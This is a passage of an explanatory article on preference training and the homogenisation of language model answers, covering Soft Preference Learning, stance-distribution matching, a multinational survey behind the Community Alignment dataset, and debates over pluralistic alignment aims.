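| Gemma 3 27B | 56% → 72% | 41% → 56% |

None of the models chose to flip the coin before training, and all of them often did afterwards. But over 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they didn't flip in over 75% of the cases where the person had. The significance of the first figure depends on how often people flipped. If they did so in 30% of cases, a model flipping at random would be wrong in 70% of its flips.

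The models had little chance of assigning coin flips to the right cases, because the training prompts described the two patients but not the person deciding, and the same pair may be easy for one person and hard for another. Two small conventional machine-learning models trained on the same data did about as well as Qwen3, at 64% and 67%. The experiment shows that a model can easily learn to express indecision, but predicting when a particular person will hesitate probably requires information about that person.

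### Changing the training objective

Instead of repairing a finished assistant, developers could change preference optimisation. Soft Preference Learning, the method proposed by Slocum and colleagues, splits the usual KL penalty into its two parts, variety and closeness to the starting model, and gives them separate weights, here called a and b:

average reward + a × entropy + b × average of ln p₀(y).

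If a share s(y) of raters prefers answer y in a choice between two, the trained model's probabilities are

π(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(b/a) × s(y)^(1/a).

Suppose the starting model recommends talking to the neighbour 80% of the time and 55% of raters prefer that advice. Ordinary training with *a* = *b* = 0.1 raises that 80% to 97%. Raising *a* to 1 and leaving *b* at 0.1 gives 58%, close to the raters' split. Raising both to 1 gives 83%, because the starting model's preference then counts in full.

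The entropy term also avoids a weakness of temperature, which acts on each token separately. If every token has a 1% chance of being nonsense, 87% of 200-token texts will contain some. Soft Preference Learning flattens the probabilities of whole texts. When Slocum and colleagues had models write 100 short stories about a doctor, a temperature of 1.4 varied the doctor's name but produced many non-words, while Soft Preference Learning increased variety with much less damage to the text.

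The best setting lay between ordinary training and an exact match to the raters' split, because quality dropped as variety increased further. This supports the idea that the usual penalty is partly responsible for the reduced variety. The stories were not compared with human ones, so the results don't show whether the added variety is human-like.

Stance-distribution matching, a method by Dierking and colleagues, lets the developer set the shares directly. It adds a penalty when the mix of viewpoints in a model's answers departs from a chosen target. In theory, the result lies between the mix that ordinary training would produce and the target:

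new share ∝ (share after ordinary training)^(1−w) × (target share)^w,

where w runs from 0 to 1 and increases with the strength of the penalty. If ordinary training gives 98% "talk", the target is 55% and w is 0.5, the new share is 89%. Within each viewpoint, the model still favours the replies with the highest rewards.

The practical version uses one language model to find questions that involve the chosen value and another to rate the answers' viewpoints. It compares the target with the answers to all these questions combined, because rating enough answers to each question would take a lot of computation. A model could therefore meet a 50/50 target without varying its answers to any one question, by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. In two preliminary tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, training promoted a different value as intended,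 and the mix of viewpoints on the chosen value moved closer to the target.

### Giving raters more to choose from

Changing the training objective can't help if raters never see a minority's preferred answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between four replies to everyday requests. One was a default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers selected the other three to express opposing values or a balance between them.

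The main analysis used two contrasts from research on the World Values Survey: secular and rational values versus traditional ones, and self-expression versus economic and physical security. People's preferences varied widely in every country. When 21 models wrote their own English replies to the same requests, nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards the opposite values in Hindi.

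This survey measured which replies people want from an assistant, not how they would answer an opinion question themselves. People chose from prepared replies, while the models wrote their own, which GPT-4o then classified. GPT-4o was 80% to 91% accurate on the prepared replies. These differences make the 41% approximate, but the models' shared lean is hard to dismiss.

Asking for "four responses that represent diverse values" in a single reply widened the range of values, while raising the temperature did not reliably do so.

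| Value | Sets of four with at least one such reply, sampled separately | Sets of four with at least one such reply, requested together |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Economic and physical security | 30% | 53% |

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then used four common methods to train models to favour each of the four values. Training on replies sampled from 21 different models worked poorly, but training on deliberately varied replies from a single model worked much better. This suggests that the models could already express the neglected values.

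The researchers used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries. With varied candidate answers, training can capture a minority's preferences, but ordinary preference optimisation would still amplify the majority if a developer pooled all the ratings. The data will probably help most when developers train for different groups or use an objective that preserves disagreement.

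### What an assistant should aim for

When a language model is used to simulate a sample of people, its answers should match the distribution of answers in the population they represent. People disagree about how an assistant should reflect the variety of human views. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims: matching the distribution of views in a population, presenting the range of reasonable views in one answer, and adopting a particular perspective when asked.

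Slocum and colleagues imagine a poll on the best way to reduce income inequality in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and the rest split among three other policies. They argue that a widely used assistant that almost always recommends raising the minimum wage could reinforce the majority's view. Dickerson and colleagues add that giving everyone the same answer hides reasonable disagreement and makes a decision harder to contest.

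Most users ask a question once, so an assistant that varies its answers to match a poll gives each user one policy, chosen partly by chance, and doesn't show them that the public is divided. A population's answers also include mistakes and prejudice, which few people want an assistant to reproduce.

Presenting several views solves the first problem, since every user sees the disagreement. It also makes answers longer and leaves users who want a recommendation without one. An assistant that gives everyone the same survey of four policies would count as both homogenised and indecisive by these studies' measures, though it may inform people better than one that picks a policy at random.

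Dierking and colleagues favour adaptation. They consider a narrow default acceptable if the context can override it, as when an assistant stops suggesting meat recipes after learning that the user is vegan. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of someone struggling with a loss, who may want either religious or secular comfort.

This works well when users reveal what they want, but otherwise the assistant has to guess. Simulated samples have exaggerated the differences between groups, which suggests that the assistant could guess from stereotypes. Meister and colleagues also warn that steering a model towards a group's views can deepen polarisation and create echo chambers. Adapting to what users say about themselves therefore seems safer than adapting to their age, sex or party.
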